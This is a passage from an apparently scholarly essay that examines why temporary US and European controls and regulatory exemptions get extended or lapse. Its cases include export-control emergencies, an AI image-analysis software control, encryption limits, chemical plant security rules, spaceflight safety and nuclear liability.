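Newer technology controls depend on the same procedure. President Trump declared an emergency over foreign information and communications technology in 2019, and President Biden declared one over sensitive technologies in "countries of concern" in 2023. Trump continued both in 2026 (Federal Register, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Securing the Information and*, 2026; Federal Register notice on sensitive technologies, 2026).

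### What the 2001 emergency still supports

The emergency declared in August 2001 is the oddest of the six, because the declared threat is partly the expiry of an American law. The Export Control Reform Act of August 2018 should have made the emergency unnecessary. The Act gave export controls a statutory basis with no end date, 78 years after the first temporary power, and kept the existing regulations in force. But a U.S. House of Representatives document, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Export Control Regulations* (2026), dated eight years to the day after the Act became law, records another continuation.

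The national emergency over export controls continues because Congress kept sections 11A, 11B and 11C of the Export Administration Act of 1979 when it repealed most of the Act in 2018. These sections provide for sanctions on foreign companies that break the export controls of American allies, or that help other countries obtain missiles or chemical and biological weapons. Congress told the president to carry them out under the emergency powers law, which requires a declared emergency. President Biden explained this in the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Export Control Regulations* (2024). President Trump's notice of the same title (2025) uses the same words with the dates changed.

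One short amendment could make those three sections permanent and end the emergency. Congress has little reason to pass one, since the yearly notice is almost no burden on the president and harms no American firm. No firm seems likely to profit from it either.

### What exporters wanted

Exporters mostly lobbied for looser rules. In 1969 they wanted more trade with Eastern Europe, and Congress loosened the law, although the Nixon administration would have preferred to renew the old one. In 1979 they complained of slow licensing and asked the government to stop restricting products that foreign companies already sold. In December 1981 President Reagan barred American companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline, and the machinery maker Caterpillar lost sales as a result. In 1985 Congress limited the president's power to break existing contracts.

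The exporters' biggest defeat came in 2001. Business groups and the new Bush administration supported a bill to replace the expired Act with a lasting one that would have made it easier to lift controls on widely available products. The Senate passed it 85 to 14 on 6 September, five days before the terrorist attacks. House committees wanted stricter controls, and the full House never voted on it. If incumbent firms had decided the matter, the emergency would probably have ended around then.

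Large exporters spent decades asking for fewer licensing requirements, which they would hardly have done if they valued any advantage that licensing gave them over smaller rivals. Such an advantage may have existed, as Peltzman's argument about fixed costs suggests.

Continuing security threats explain much of why the controls lasted. The Soviet Union was a military rival until 1991, and afterwards officials worried about weapons proliferation and then about China. Almost everyone in Congress agreed that the country needed some export controls.

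The danger does not explain why Congress left the controls under emergency powers for so long. Members disagreed about how strict the controls should be and about what else to put in the bill. In November 1990, for example, President George H. W. Bush refused to sign a new export bill because it would have forced him to impose sanctions over chemical and biological weapons. An expiry date would normally push both sides to compromise, since each would rather have an imperfect law than none. The emergency powers removed most of that pressure because the regulations continued as before and each side could wait for a better bill.

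Commerce Department officials complained for years that the penalties under emergency law were too low to deter violations. Congress raised them in 2007, which removed one reason to replace emergency law with a new statute.

The government has had the power to license exports since 1940, but the list of products that need a licence has changed many times. Exporters won important fights over that list, including over encryption and fast computers. Their lobbying helps explain which products the government controlled, but not why it kept its licensing power.

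### Britain's wartime powers

Britain's export controls lasted even more easily. Parliament passed the Import, Export and Customs Powers (Defence) Act on 1 September 1939, the day Germany invaded Poland. The Act let ministers restrict any export by order until the government formally declared the emergency over. No government did so, and in 1990 Parliament made the powers permanent by repealing the provision that would have ended the Act.

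American presidents had to publish a notice every year to keep their powers, whereas British ministers kept theirs without taking any action. Ministers also had reason to like this arrangement because they could change the rules without asking Parliament.

The powers attracted wide attention only after a scandal. In 1992 three executives of Matrix Churchill, a machine tool company, were tried for deceiving officials to obtain licences for exports to Iraq. The trial collapsed when evidence emerged that the government had known what the exports were for. Sir Richard Scott, the judge who investigated, criticised successive governments in his 1996 report for keeping emergency powers that left Parliament with little oversight of export policy. Parliament replaced those powers with the Export Control Act 2002. Machine tool makers had lobbied during the 1980s for permission to sell to Iraq, so here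 too the firms wanted looser controls.

### Secret inventions

American patent law allows secrecy orders, which restrict inventors rather than exporters. A patent applicant under such an order may not publish or disclose the invention without permission, and the Patent Office withholds the patent. Congress first allowed these orders in 1917, for the duration of the First World War. It revived the power in July 1940 for two years, then extended it until the end of the Second World War. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which became law in early 1952, made the power permanent.

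Defence agencies review patent applications and request secrecy orders, which normally last a year. An order can be renewed each time the agency finds that the national interest requires it. During a declared emergency, though, orders continue until six months after the emergency ends. Truman's Korean War declaration therefore allowed orders to remain in force for more than two decades without annual review. Reviews resumed in 1979, after the National Emergencies Act ended the declaration's effect. In recent years more than 5,000 orders have been in force at a time.

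It is hard to identify an incumbent that keeps this system going. An inventor under a secrecy order loses customers and foreign patents, and can ask the government for compensation but may not get much. The defence agencies are the obvious supporters. They decide which inventions are dangerous and lose little if they are too cautious, but they are also best placed to recognise a real danger. Outsiders cannot see the inventions, so they have difficulty checking the agencies' judgement. We cannot tell from the number of orders whether the system is well run or badly overused.

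### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of September 1950 is a better candidate for the lobbying explanation. Congress passed it, with a sunset clause, for the Korean War. In 1953 Congress let four of the Act's seven original titles expire, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. These were the powers to requisition property, set prices and wages, settle labour disputes, and control consumer and property loans.

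Of the surviving parts, Title I lets the president require companies to put government contracts ahead of other orders, and Title III lets the government give companies loans, grants and purchase guarantees. Title VII contains general provisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) counts at least 53 reauthorisations since 1950, or about one every 17 months. The Act has lapsed at least twice in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025, and Congress revived it both times.

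The powers that ended in 1953 could anger almost anyone with a wage, a mortgage or a factory, while one of those that survived gives companies money. This fits the lobbying explanation, but it also fits the simpler explanation that price and wage controls are unpopular and the fighting in Korea stopped that year.

Since then, the first Trump and Biden administrations have used the Defense Production Act against COVID-19, Biden later used it for munitions and clean energy, and the second Trump administration has used it for minerals and energy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for it since the 2020 fiscal year, and the Defense Department asked for about $30.4 billion for 2027 alone. Companies that expect some of this money have good reason to want the Act renewed. So do politicians of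 both parties, who may object to particular uses but can expect their own side to use it later.

In April 2026 a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would extend the Act to September 2031. Since no one voted against it, the bill would probably have done as well without any lobbying. The bill would also limit the president's use of Title I to responding to a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. The national emergency condition may restrict presidents less than it appears to, since dozens of national emergencies are already in force.

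Meanwhile the Act survives on short extensions, much as old copyrights did. It was due to expire on 30 September 2026, but a Senate bill of August 2026 moved the date to 11 December (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). A stopgap funding law running to the same date passed the Senate by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48 (GovCon Wire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, 2026), and the president signed it in early September. The government continued to use the Act, announcing up to $150 million for oil refineries on 8 October (Department of Energy, *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026).

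### Software for analysing satellite images

In January 2020 the Commerce Department put a temporary export control on a kind of AI software. Its history is easy to trace because the department had to publish every extension. The control used a "holding" classification that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the department's export controls, created in 2012. The classification lets officials quickly restrict a product that no existing category covers if they think it gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage.

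The classification lasts one year. The Bureau can extend it for a second and a third year, but only if the government has asked the relevant international group to adopt the same control. For any longer extension, the Under Secretary who heads the Bureau must find that it serves national security or foreign policy, and publish that finding. If nobody acts, the product moves to EAR99, the category for goods that most customers abroad can buy without a licence.

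According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020), the control covered software for training a deep convolutional neural network, a type of AI model suited to images, to find objects in satellite pictures and similar data. To fall under it, a program had to do four things:

- give the user a graphical interface for marking objects, such as vehicles or houses, as examples of what to look for and what to ignore;
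- adjust the positive examples so that differences of scale, colour and rotation matter less;
- train the network on the examples;
- use the trained network to find the object in other images by matching its rotational pattern.

The control did not cover a program that did only three of these. Exporters of software that did all four needed a licence for every country except Canada, and the only exemption was for US government agencies.

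The Bureau issued this as an interim final rule and gave the public until 6 March to comment. The law firm Akin Gump (2020) encouraged machine learning experts to comment, including on whether foreign companies already offered similar software. If they did, the control would reduce American sales without keeping the technology from anyone.

The government wanted the Wassenaar Arrangement to adopt the control. This group of about 40 countries coordinates controls on arms and on civilian goods with military uses. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2020), told clients that if Wassenaar declined, the software would move to EAR99. The government submitted its proposal within the first year, but the group did not meet in 2020 because of the pandemic. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Technical Amendments to the Export Administration Regulations* (2021) gave this as the reason for a one-year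 extension. A year later the bureau's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) extended the control to 6 January 2023, because Wassenaar had not had enough time to discuss the proposal when it met in 2021.

In the 2022 notice, the Bureau also described the software as an "emerging technology", which it had not done in the first two. The 2018 Act requires the department to control such technologies, so the new label could have helped justify a permanent rule.

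No such rule seems to have followed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's table of holding classifications still gives 6 January 2023 as the software's end date. The same table in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, showed no amendment after January 2022 when checked in June 2026. An extension past three years would have required a published finding and a new date. The control therefore very probably lapsed in January 2023, although nobody announced it. The software's listing doesn't show that the control is still in force, because the table also lists an epoxy whose classification was due to end in 2016.

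Wassenaar may have adopted a similar control at its December 2022 meeting. Even so, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) did not put that meeting's decisions into American law until October 2023, so the software would have been free of the holding classification for nine months. Agreement had also become harder to reach by the December meeting, because Wassenaar works by consensus and Russia, a member, had invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

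Nothing in the three notices suggests that any company asked for the control or its extensions. The recorded reason for each extension was a delay at Wassenaar. The firms that sold the software would have been better off without the control, which then ended without any visible campaign against it.

The export-control emergency would also have ended if nobody had acted, yet presidents have continued it every year since 2001. A president can do this by reissuing last year's notice with new dates, while a senior official would have had to justify a fourth year of the software control personally and in public. Ending the emergency would also remove the legal basis for three kinds of sanctions, while ending the software control freed one narrowly defined product. An official worried about blame would therefore have found it much easier to let the software control go.

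## Temporary controls that ended

If incumbent lobbying decides which temporary controls last, controls that established firms want should survive, and controls they oppose should weaken or lapse. US limits on encryption, fast computers and assault weapons fit this prediction, since established firms opposed them and they weakened or lapsed. But security rules for chemical plants ended even though established firms wanted them. That case matters more because the argument is about why governments extend controls.

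### Encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the time it takes to try every possible key, so a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long to break this way as a 40-bit key. Americans could use encryption of any strength at home, but the government classed it as a munition for export because it wanted to keep reading foreign communications.

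The export rules also limited the encryption Americans could buy, because computer companies typically made more than half their sales abroad and did not want to build a stronger version of each product for the home market (Diffie and Landau, *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, 2005). The Clinton administration used this leverage to promote key recovery, a system in which a third party keeps a spare key that the police can obtain with legal authority. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* dates most of the steps by which the government relaxed the policy.

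| Date | What companies could export more easily |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Products with keys of up to 40 bits |
| December 1996 | 56-bit products whose makers promised key recovery within two years, and products of any strength that already had it |
| May 1997 | Products of any strength designed for financial transactions |
| September 1998 | 56-bit products without key recovery, except to seven countries |
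| January 2000 | Products of any strength, after a technical review, to most customers outside those seven countries |
| October 2000 | The same products to governments as well as companies in 23 countries, with no waiting period |

The administration meant its interim final rule of December 1996 to last two years. Licences ran for six months at a time, and officials renewed them only if the company was making progress on key recovery. The temporary rule was supposed to lead to a lasting system, but the administration dropped the key recovery condition for 56-bit products before the two years were up.

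Industry had lobbied hard for looser controls on encryption exports. In March 1998 more than 100 companies and organisations, including Microsoft and the National Rifle Association, formed a coalition called Americans for Computer Privacy. A House bill to loosen the controls gained 257 co-sponsors, well over half the chamber, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*. The bill's support was weaker than that number suggests, because two of the five committees that approved it rewrote it to give the president more power over encryption exports. Diffie and Landau think its supporters never came close to the votes they needed to override a veto. In September 1999 the administration gave way and promised new regulations, which let it keep its legal authority.

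Diffie and Landau, who worked for the computer maker Sun Microsystems, credit several causes besides lobbying. The internet created a demand for encryption and made software harder to contain. Programmers abroad could add strong encryption to freely available American code. European governments loosened their own rules after learning about an American-led surveillance network. A federal appeals court ruled that a graduate student had a free-speech right to publish encryption code. The US military also wanted to buy ordinary commercial software with good security.

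By contrast, *A Milestone in Encryption Control* attributes the defeat of key recovery mainly to industry's argument about global markets. The two accounts can be reconciled. Companies had complained about lost sales for years, but the complaint became much harder to dismiss once foreign rivals sold comparable products. A 1999 study found more than 800 encryption products from 35 foreign countries. Lobbying probably sped up the change, but the control was already losing its effect.

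After the September 11 attacks, Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption. Neither the Bush administration nor other members of Congress joined him, and he dropped the idea within weeks.

### Fast computers

Officials required a licence to export computers above a certain speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The threshold depended on the destination, and officials kept raising the thresholds, including in January 1996. *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* reports that in 1997 several computers reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a military buyer in China without a licence.

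Congress responded to the visible danger by making exporters notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a country such as China or Russia. If any of four departments objected within ten days, the exporter had to apply for a licence. The industry opposed the tighter control, which did not last long.

| Date | Threshold for sales to countries such as China and Russia (MTOPS) |
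|---|---|
| November 1997 | 2,000 |
| January 2000 | 6,500 |
| August 2000 | 12,500 |
| February 2001 | 28,000 |
| March 2001 | 85,000 |
| Announced January 2002 | 190,000 |

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, calculated that the licensing threshold had risen nearly a thousandfold since 1993. The threshold had therefore doubled about every ten months for eight years, while chip speeds were doubling roughly every 18 months. Some of the difference may have been the threshold catching up with existing technology, and manufacturers were also putting more processors in each machine.

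The evidence that industry influenced the decision is better here than for encryption. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) traces the last increase to an August 2001 letter from an industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports. The law required the president to justify each increase to Congress, partly by showing that foreign companies could supply similar machines. The justification named ten manufacturers that would sell computers of about this speed by early 2002. GAO contacted them and found that only one, Unisys, was making such computers. Commerce officials said they had not formally studied foreign suppliers because industry had made its case informally.

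Johnson (2000), in *Export Controls*, told a Senate committee that the administration had based earlier threshold increases on manufacturers' forecasts of what they would soon mass-produce, not on actual sales. The Commerce Department disputed GAO's 2002 findings. The State Department argued that buyers could get the same power by linking ordinary computers together, although a Defense Department analysis had concluded that linked machines were not equivalent. The thresholds would have had to rise eventually, since a fixed limit would soon have covered ordinary office computers, but the companies' forecasts appear to have affected when the thresholds rose and by how much.

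### Assault weapons

Unlike the export limits, the federal ban on assault weapons had a fixed end date. In September 1994, Congress banned for ten years the manufacture and sale of certain semi-automatic firearms and the sale of large ammunition magazines. The ban covered 19 named types of gun and others with particular physical features.

Both sides agreed that gun violence was a danger but disagreed about whether the ban reduced it. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiautomatic Assault Weapons Ban* (2004) describes opponents' arguments that the features were largely cosmetic and that criminals used such guns in only a small fraction of violent crimes. The National Institute of Justice's *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban* (2004), a study for the Justice Department, reported mixed results.

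In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to renew the federal assault weapons ban for ten years. The renewal was an amendment to a bill the NRA badly wanted, which would have protected gun makers and dealers from some lawsuits. According to Senator Feinstein, who had sponsored the renewal, the NRA then turned against the bill. The Senate defeated it 90 to 8. The Washington Times (2004) attributes the result to a coalition of liberals who opposed the legal protection and conservatives who opposed the ban. House leaders refused to hold a vote on renewal, and the ban expired on 13 September.

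In a statement that day, NRA-ILA (2004), the NRA's lobbying arm, thanked its supporters for ten years of activism. They probably deserve much of the credit, but the NRA represents gun owners, and in March it gave up legal protection that manufacturers stood to gain. Congress passed similar protection in 2005, so manufacturers lost little. Still, the NRA's choice suggests that the campaign depended more on gun owners' beliefs than on the industry's profits.

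The ban's end date mattered at least as much as the lobbying. If Congress had made the ban permanent in 1994, it would have stayed in force until both houses passed a repeal, which was unlikely with 52 senators on record for renewal. President Bush had also promised in his 2000 campaign to renew the ban, according to a speech in the Congressional Record of 8 September 2004.

### Chemical plants

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards are the strongest counterexample to the lobbying explanation, because the main firms they covered wanted to keep them. Congress authorised the standards in one section of a 2006 spending law, and the Department of Homeland Security put them into effect in 2007.

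GAO's *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report, describes how the controls on chemical facilities worked. Facilities had to report if they held more than a set amount of certain dangerous chemicals. In 2023 officials classed about 3,200 of the country's 45,000 chemical facilities as high-risk. Each of these needed a security plan that met 18 standards, and inspectors were to visit every two years. Facilities also had to have anyone with access to sensitive areas checked against the government's terrorist watchlist.

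Congress renewed the authority four times. The last time, in 2020, the chairman of the responsible Senate committee preferred voluntary measures, while his colleagues wanted seven more years. They settled on three, according to *Senate Passes Three-Year CFATS Reauthorization*, a newsletter from ILTA, an association of storage terminals that had lobbied for renewal.

On 25 July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 for a two-year extension. The next day, one day before the deadline, Senator Gary Peters asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. He named Dow, BASF, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the American Chemistry Council among those who wanted an even longer extension. Senator Rand Paul objected, which blocked the request. The Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024* (2023) contains the exchange.

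Paul complained that the committee had held no hearings on whether the programme worked, and he thought owners would protect expensive plants without it. He also argued, much as Peltzman does, that big businesses often like regulations because they keep new companies out. He still offered to let the programme continue if the Senate also passed his bill to check every new proposal for overlap with existing programmes. Peters refused because several committees had concerns about that bill. The programme's authority then expired.

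Paul's objection explains why the rules lapsed that week, but not why they were still lapsed in September 2026. Supporters could have used the Senate's ordinary procedure, which takes longer but does not require unanimity. Representative Laurel Lee proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill, and the trade publisher 3E reports broad industry support for reviving the programme. Meanwhile, the government lost much of its capacity to run the programme, as wider cuts to the responsible agency reduced chemical security staff from 214 in the 2024 fiscal year to 52 a year later.

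Companies told GAO that the watchlist checks were the part of the programme they missed most, because only the government can consult the list. The checks had cost about $500,000 a year. GAO recommended offering voluntary checks, but in August 2026 the department refused, citing legal, privacy and resource problems. The checks had found 13 people on the watchlist out of about 500,000, or roughly one in 38,000. That could mean the danger was small, or that the programme stopped a few people who could have done enormous harm.

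It is unclear whether the rules gave large companies rents. The rules may have kept out smaller competitors, as Paul suspected, but since the lapse the companies have mostly complained about losing a cheap government service and experienced contacts. The companies may also have lobbied less hard than they would have for something more valuable. After the lapse they could keep the fences they had built and no longer had to satisfy inspectors. The case shows that controls can end despite incumbents' public support, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when incumbents would lose a lot of money.

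The renewal date probably also hurt the authority's chances of being extended. It expired in late July, when Congress had no urgent spending bill to attach an extension to. According to the blog Chemical Facility Security News (2023), the House bill originally had an end date that would have allowed later extensions to go into must-pass bills, but a committee changed it to another July date. By contrast, a law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats remains in force until 11 December 2026 under a stopgap. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks and utilities want the law extended through 2035.

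### What incumbent support adds

These four cases were chosen because the controls weakened or ended, which creates the same selection bias as choosing famous controls that survived. They therefore cannot show how often incumbents get their way, but they help show which factors matter besides incumbent lobbying.

| | Who bore the cost | Who had to act for it to continue | Who could end it or block renewal | Was the danger visible? |
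|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Exporters and users | The administration | The administration | Mostly not, because intelligence work is secret |
| Fast computers | Exporters | Nobody, unless the president wanted a new threshold | The president, after giving Congress time to review | Briefly, after the 1997 sales |
| Assault weapons | Makers, dealers and buyers | Both houses and the president | The leaders of either house, or the president | Yes, but the ban's effect was in dispute |
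| Chemical plants | Chemical companies and taxpayers | Both houses and the president | One senator, when time was short | Hardly |

Firms did not always oppose controls that cost them money. Exporters and chemical companies both paid to comply, but exporters were competing with foreign firms that did not have to. The chemical rules applied to high-risk facilities across the United States, so a company's domestic rivals often had to pay too.

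The number of people who could block renewal seems to matter more. Computer makers needed to persuade only the administration, much as Vail had needed to persuade only Burleson to raise telephone charges. The chemical companies had the support of the House and nearly all the Senate, but a single senator can block a request for unanimous consent.

Visible danger had less consistent effects. It led to tighter computer controls after the 1997 sales, but it did not keep the assault weapons ban from expiring or bring back the encryption controls after September 11.

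A control can survive without support from incumbents, as export licensing did for decades while exporters lobbied to loosen it. The chemical rules ended even though incumbents supported them. Incumbent support probably helps, but the four earlier renewals of the chemical rules are poor evidence for this because the programme also had support from both parties. The first copyright extension and the dye makers' valuation rule are better evidence because the firms overcame real opposition. Incumbents probably find it easiest to keep a control when it has no end date, or when they can attach its renewal to a bill that Congress has to pass.

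## Temporary relief from regulation that was extended

Governments also adopt temporary measures that free companies from a tax, a liability or a safety rule. If firms defend whatever they profit from, they should defend this relief as hard as the dye makers defended their embargo. Their role should also be easier to see, because often no security agency is asking for the same extension. Four examples have lasted well beyond their first end date, but they are well-known survivors, so we can't tell from them how often relief ends on time.

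| Relief | Original period | Extensions | Main supporters | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US ban on state taxes on internet access | 1998 to 2001 | Eight, then permanent in 2016 | Large majorities in Congress | Taxes could hold back a new medium |
| US ban on safety rules for people aboard commercial spacecraft | 2004 to 2012 | At least six, now to January 2028 | Spaceflight industry groups | Companies need experience before rules |
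| US cap on liability for nuclear accidents | 1957 to 1967 | Several, now to the end of 2065 | Senators of both parties, the nuclear industry | Companies would not build reactors without it |
| EU exemption letting message services scan for child abuse material | 2021 to 2024 | One, then a lapse and a new law to April 2028 | The Commission, most governments, large platforms, child-rights groups | Scanning should stay lawful until permanent rules exist |

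### Taxes on internet access

The Internet Tax Freedom Act of October 1998 stopped state and local governments from taxing internet access for three years. It also barred double taxation of online sales and taxes that singled out online trade. Like proposals to limit state AI laws, it was a federal ban on state action. States that already taxed internet access could keep doing so, which gave them less reason to oppose the Act.

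The ban lapsed in November 2001 for four weeks and again in November 2003 for 13 months. Congress made the second renewal retroactive, according to The Tax Adviser (2015), so it would have outlawed any new tax a state had started during the gap. The Congressional Research Service traces some later changes in the law to disputes with the states, some of which had taxed DSL, an early form of broadband, by classing it as a telecommunications service.

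The Congressional Research Service (2015) counts eight extensions, five in 2014 and 2015. One lasted 11 days. In February 2016 Congress made the ban permanent as part of a trade enforcement bill, which the Senate passed 75 to 20 (The Tax Adviser, 2016).

By then the relief had outlasted its original reason, the industry's infancy, much as a control can outlast an emergency. About 26% of American households used the internet in 1998, compared with 74.4% in 2013.

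Internet providers gained from the ban on taxing internet access, but so did nearly everyone who paid for a connection, and senators could see without any lobbying that a new tax would be unpopular. By Levinson and Sachs's definition, the ban was probably not entrenched, because a majority still wanted it. The states lost potential revenue and were well able to organise, so providers may have had to lobby for some of the extensions, but the votes are easy to explain without that lobbying.

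### Safety rules for spacecraft

In 2004 Congress expected companies to start flying paying passengers into space soon. It made the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responsible for the safety of people on board, but barred it from proposing rules to protect them for eight years, except in response to a death, a serious injury or a dangerous near miss. The industry calls this ban the "learning period". Companies had to tell passengers in writing what the risks were and that the government had not certified the vehicle.

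The first extensions can be explained without lobbying. The ban was meant to last until enough flights had taken place to show what rules were needed, as SpacePolicyOnline's *FAA Reauthorization Clears Congress, Extends Learning Period* reports, and the flights came much later than Congress had expected. In 2012 Congress extended the ban to 2015, and in 2015 it extended it again to 2023.

This explanation is weaker for the most recent extensions. Companies had flown more missions since 2021 than in the previous 17 years, and in 2023 the FAA told Congress that both it and the industry were ready to move to a new safety framework. But major industry groups wanted the ban to continue until the industry had matured and made more progress on voluntary standards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025). Congress sided with the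 industry groups. In May 2024, after several short extensions, it extended the ban to January 2025, and that December's defence bill extended it to January 2028.

The rules will probably be delayed longer than those three years suggest. The FAA had estimated it could publish a final rule in about 2028 if the ban ended in January 2025. At the same pace, if the ban ends in January 2028, the FAA would publish a final rule in about 2031, some 27 years after Congress gave it the job.

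The industry's argument has some merit. Of 36 suborbital launches with people on board, one ended in disaster, the 2014 test flight of Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo, which killed a crew member. That is a failure rate of 2.8%, but with so few flights the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 15%. This is too uncertain to be a good basis for detailed engineering rules or for confidence that the vehicles are safe. By comparison, US airlines have fewer than 0.15 accidents per 100,000 scheduled flights. The 2014 crash met the conditions for an early rule, but the FAA did not write one, and the accident investigators did not recommend any.

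Of the four cases, this one offers the best evidence that lobbying kept a measure in place. Only three American companies can launch people into space, so the benefit goes to very few firms. The industry's request is on record, and the FAA, the agency that knew most about the danger, advised against it, which rules out the most common rival explanation for an extension. The industry did not get all it wanted at first; SpaceNews reported that many companies had hoped for a longer extension than the one they got in May 2024. Members of Congress may also have believed, without prompting, that rules would stifle a young American industry. They had believed that in 2004, but by 2024 the FAA was telling them otherwise.

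### Liability for nuclear accidents

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits how much the nuclear industry must pay after an accident. If the limit were $15 billion and an accident did $40 billion of damage, the companies would owe $15 billion and the victims would bear the other $25 billion unless Congress paid it. This kind of relief costs the government nothing in a normal year, so Congress doesn't have to weigh it against other spending in the budget.

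Congress first set the limit for ten years. Supporters argued from the beginning that nobody could commercialise nuclear power without it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2024). Congress has since extended the Act several times. In March 2024, a spending law moved its expiry from the end of 2025 to the end of 2065. A 40-year extension is permanent for most practical purposes, since few of the members who voted for it will still be in Congress when it expires.

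The Act's supporters and opponents agree that it matters a great deal to the industry. *Capito, Carper Secure Key Nuclear Energy Extension in Funding Bill*, from Senator Capito's office, credits the Act with providing the certainty that let nuclear power grow to about a fifth of American electricity. Beyond Nuclear, a group that opposes nuclear power, thinks the industry would never have built its first reactor without the Act.

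In *Biden approves extension of Price-Anderson Act* (2024), Beyond Nuclear also blames the nuclear lobby for the extensions and complains that Congress passed the latest one without a hearing. That is a fair complaint about a 40-year law, but it does not show who was responsible for the extension. The House and Senate had already included extensions of different lengths in their versions of a larger nuclear bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Daily on Energy*. Lobbyists may have influenced the choice of 40 years, but some extension would very probably have passed without them because both parties wanted more nuclear power.

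### Scanning private messages in Europe

The European case is the only one of the four in which opponents defeated an extension outright. Some webmail and messaging companies have long checked users' messages for images of child sexual abuse. They mostly use hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of each image with a database of confirmed abuse images. In December 2020 a change in EU law brought these services under rules protecting the confidentiality of communications, which would have made the checks unlawful. A 2021 regulation therefore exempted the checks until August 2024, by which time the EU was supposed to have permanent rules.

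The European Commission proposed permanent rules in May 2022, but its draft would also have allowed scanning of end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and the recipient can read. Parliament rejected that idea, and so did the member states after years of argument. In April 2024 the EU extended the exemption to 3 April 2026 because it still had no agreement on permanent rules. In December 2025 the Commission proposed extending it by another two years. Parliament wanted a shorter and narrower extension, and the talks failed.

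On 19 March 2026 Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft, Snapchat and TikTok wrote in a joint statement that letting the exemption expire was irresponsible, and added, "It must be extended" (Google, *EU lawmakers must act now to ensure the continued protection of children*, 2026). Parliament then rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions (European Parliament, *Child sexual abuse online*, 2026).

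When the exemption expired, four of the companies announced in Microsoft's *Reaffirming our commitment to child safety* (2026) that they would continue "voluntary action" against such material. Scanning was now illegal, but another EU law still made them responsible for removing illegal content from their services, according to a report reproduced by the Internet Watch Foundation, a child-protection charity. An extension would therefore mainly have given the companies legal safety. It is hard to see how it would have raised their profits or kept out competitors.

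The exemption came back in July. An expired law cannot be extended, so the member states' governments, meeting in the Council, proposed the old text as a new regulation and sent it to Parliament for a second reading. Rejecting a proposal at that stage takes an absolute majority of all members, or 360 votes, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026). Members voted 314 to 276 for rejection, with 17 abstentions, so the text survived by 46 votes.

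The exemption's supporters gained 48 votes between March and July, mostly because fewer members abstained, so the companies and the nearly 250 child-rights organisations that shared their concern may have persuaded some undecided members. But 311 opponents were enough to defeat the extension in March, while 314 were not enough to stop its replacement in July. The German news site netzpolitik.org attributes the result to a manoeuvre by Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola (Rudl's *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026)).

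The opponents won a concession when Parliament amended the text to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages. On 23 July the governments accepted the amendment, with only Hungary voting against. France recorded its "serious concern" about the exclusion, according to the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), but agreed so that companies could start reporting material again.

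The new exemption runs to 3 April 2028, and negotiators are trying to write a lasting version into the permanent law. The next round of talks is due on 8 December 2026. Parliament wants to limit scanning to known images and to particular suspects, with a judge's approval. At least nine governments want companies to be free to scan for new images and for adults grooming children as well, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026).

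The companies' lobbying is easy to document because they published it, but its effect is much harder to find. The Commission had proposed the extension three months before the companies' joint statement, and the companies lost the first vote after the statement. They may have lobbied privately earlier, but child-rights groups and most governments also wanted the extension for their own reasons.

### Whether "ratchet" is the right word

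Higgs's ratchet concerns powers that governments gain in a crisis, but in these four cases governments agreed to do less than they otherwise would have, mostly without a crisis. We could also use "ratchet" for lasting reductions in regulation, but then it would mean little more than that temporary measures often last.

A simpler idea, that whoever benefits from the present rule defends it, would explain why both controls and exemptions tend to last. Coate and Morris's model already works this way, since it applies equally to an import licence and a ban on safety rules. The idea avoids Posner and Vermeule's objection to the ratchet because it does not assume that powers move in only one direction. The long growth of government would then need some other cause, such as the change in attitudes that Higgs describes.

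Noll's warning about looking for winners applies here too, so the idea is useful only if it identifies the beneficiaries in advance and is sometimes wrong. It was wrong about AT&T, which asked Congress to end a federal takeover that guaranteed its profits. Even when it correctly identifies the defenders, it does not predict whether they will win. The chemical companies and the European platforms were large, organised and on good terms with most of the officials concerned, but their rules still expired.

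How an extension passes seems to matter at least as much. In all three American relief cases, Congress put extensions into laws it had to pass for other reasons. It used spending laws for internet taxes and nuclear liability, and aviation, spending and defence laws for spaceflight. A member who disliked the extension would have had to vote against the whole package. In Europe, the exemption failed as a standalone measure that needed a majority to pass, and returned when its opponents needed a majority to block it.

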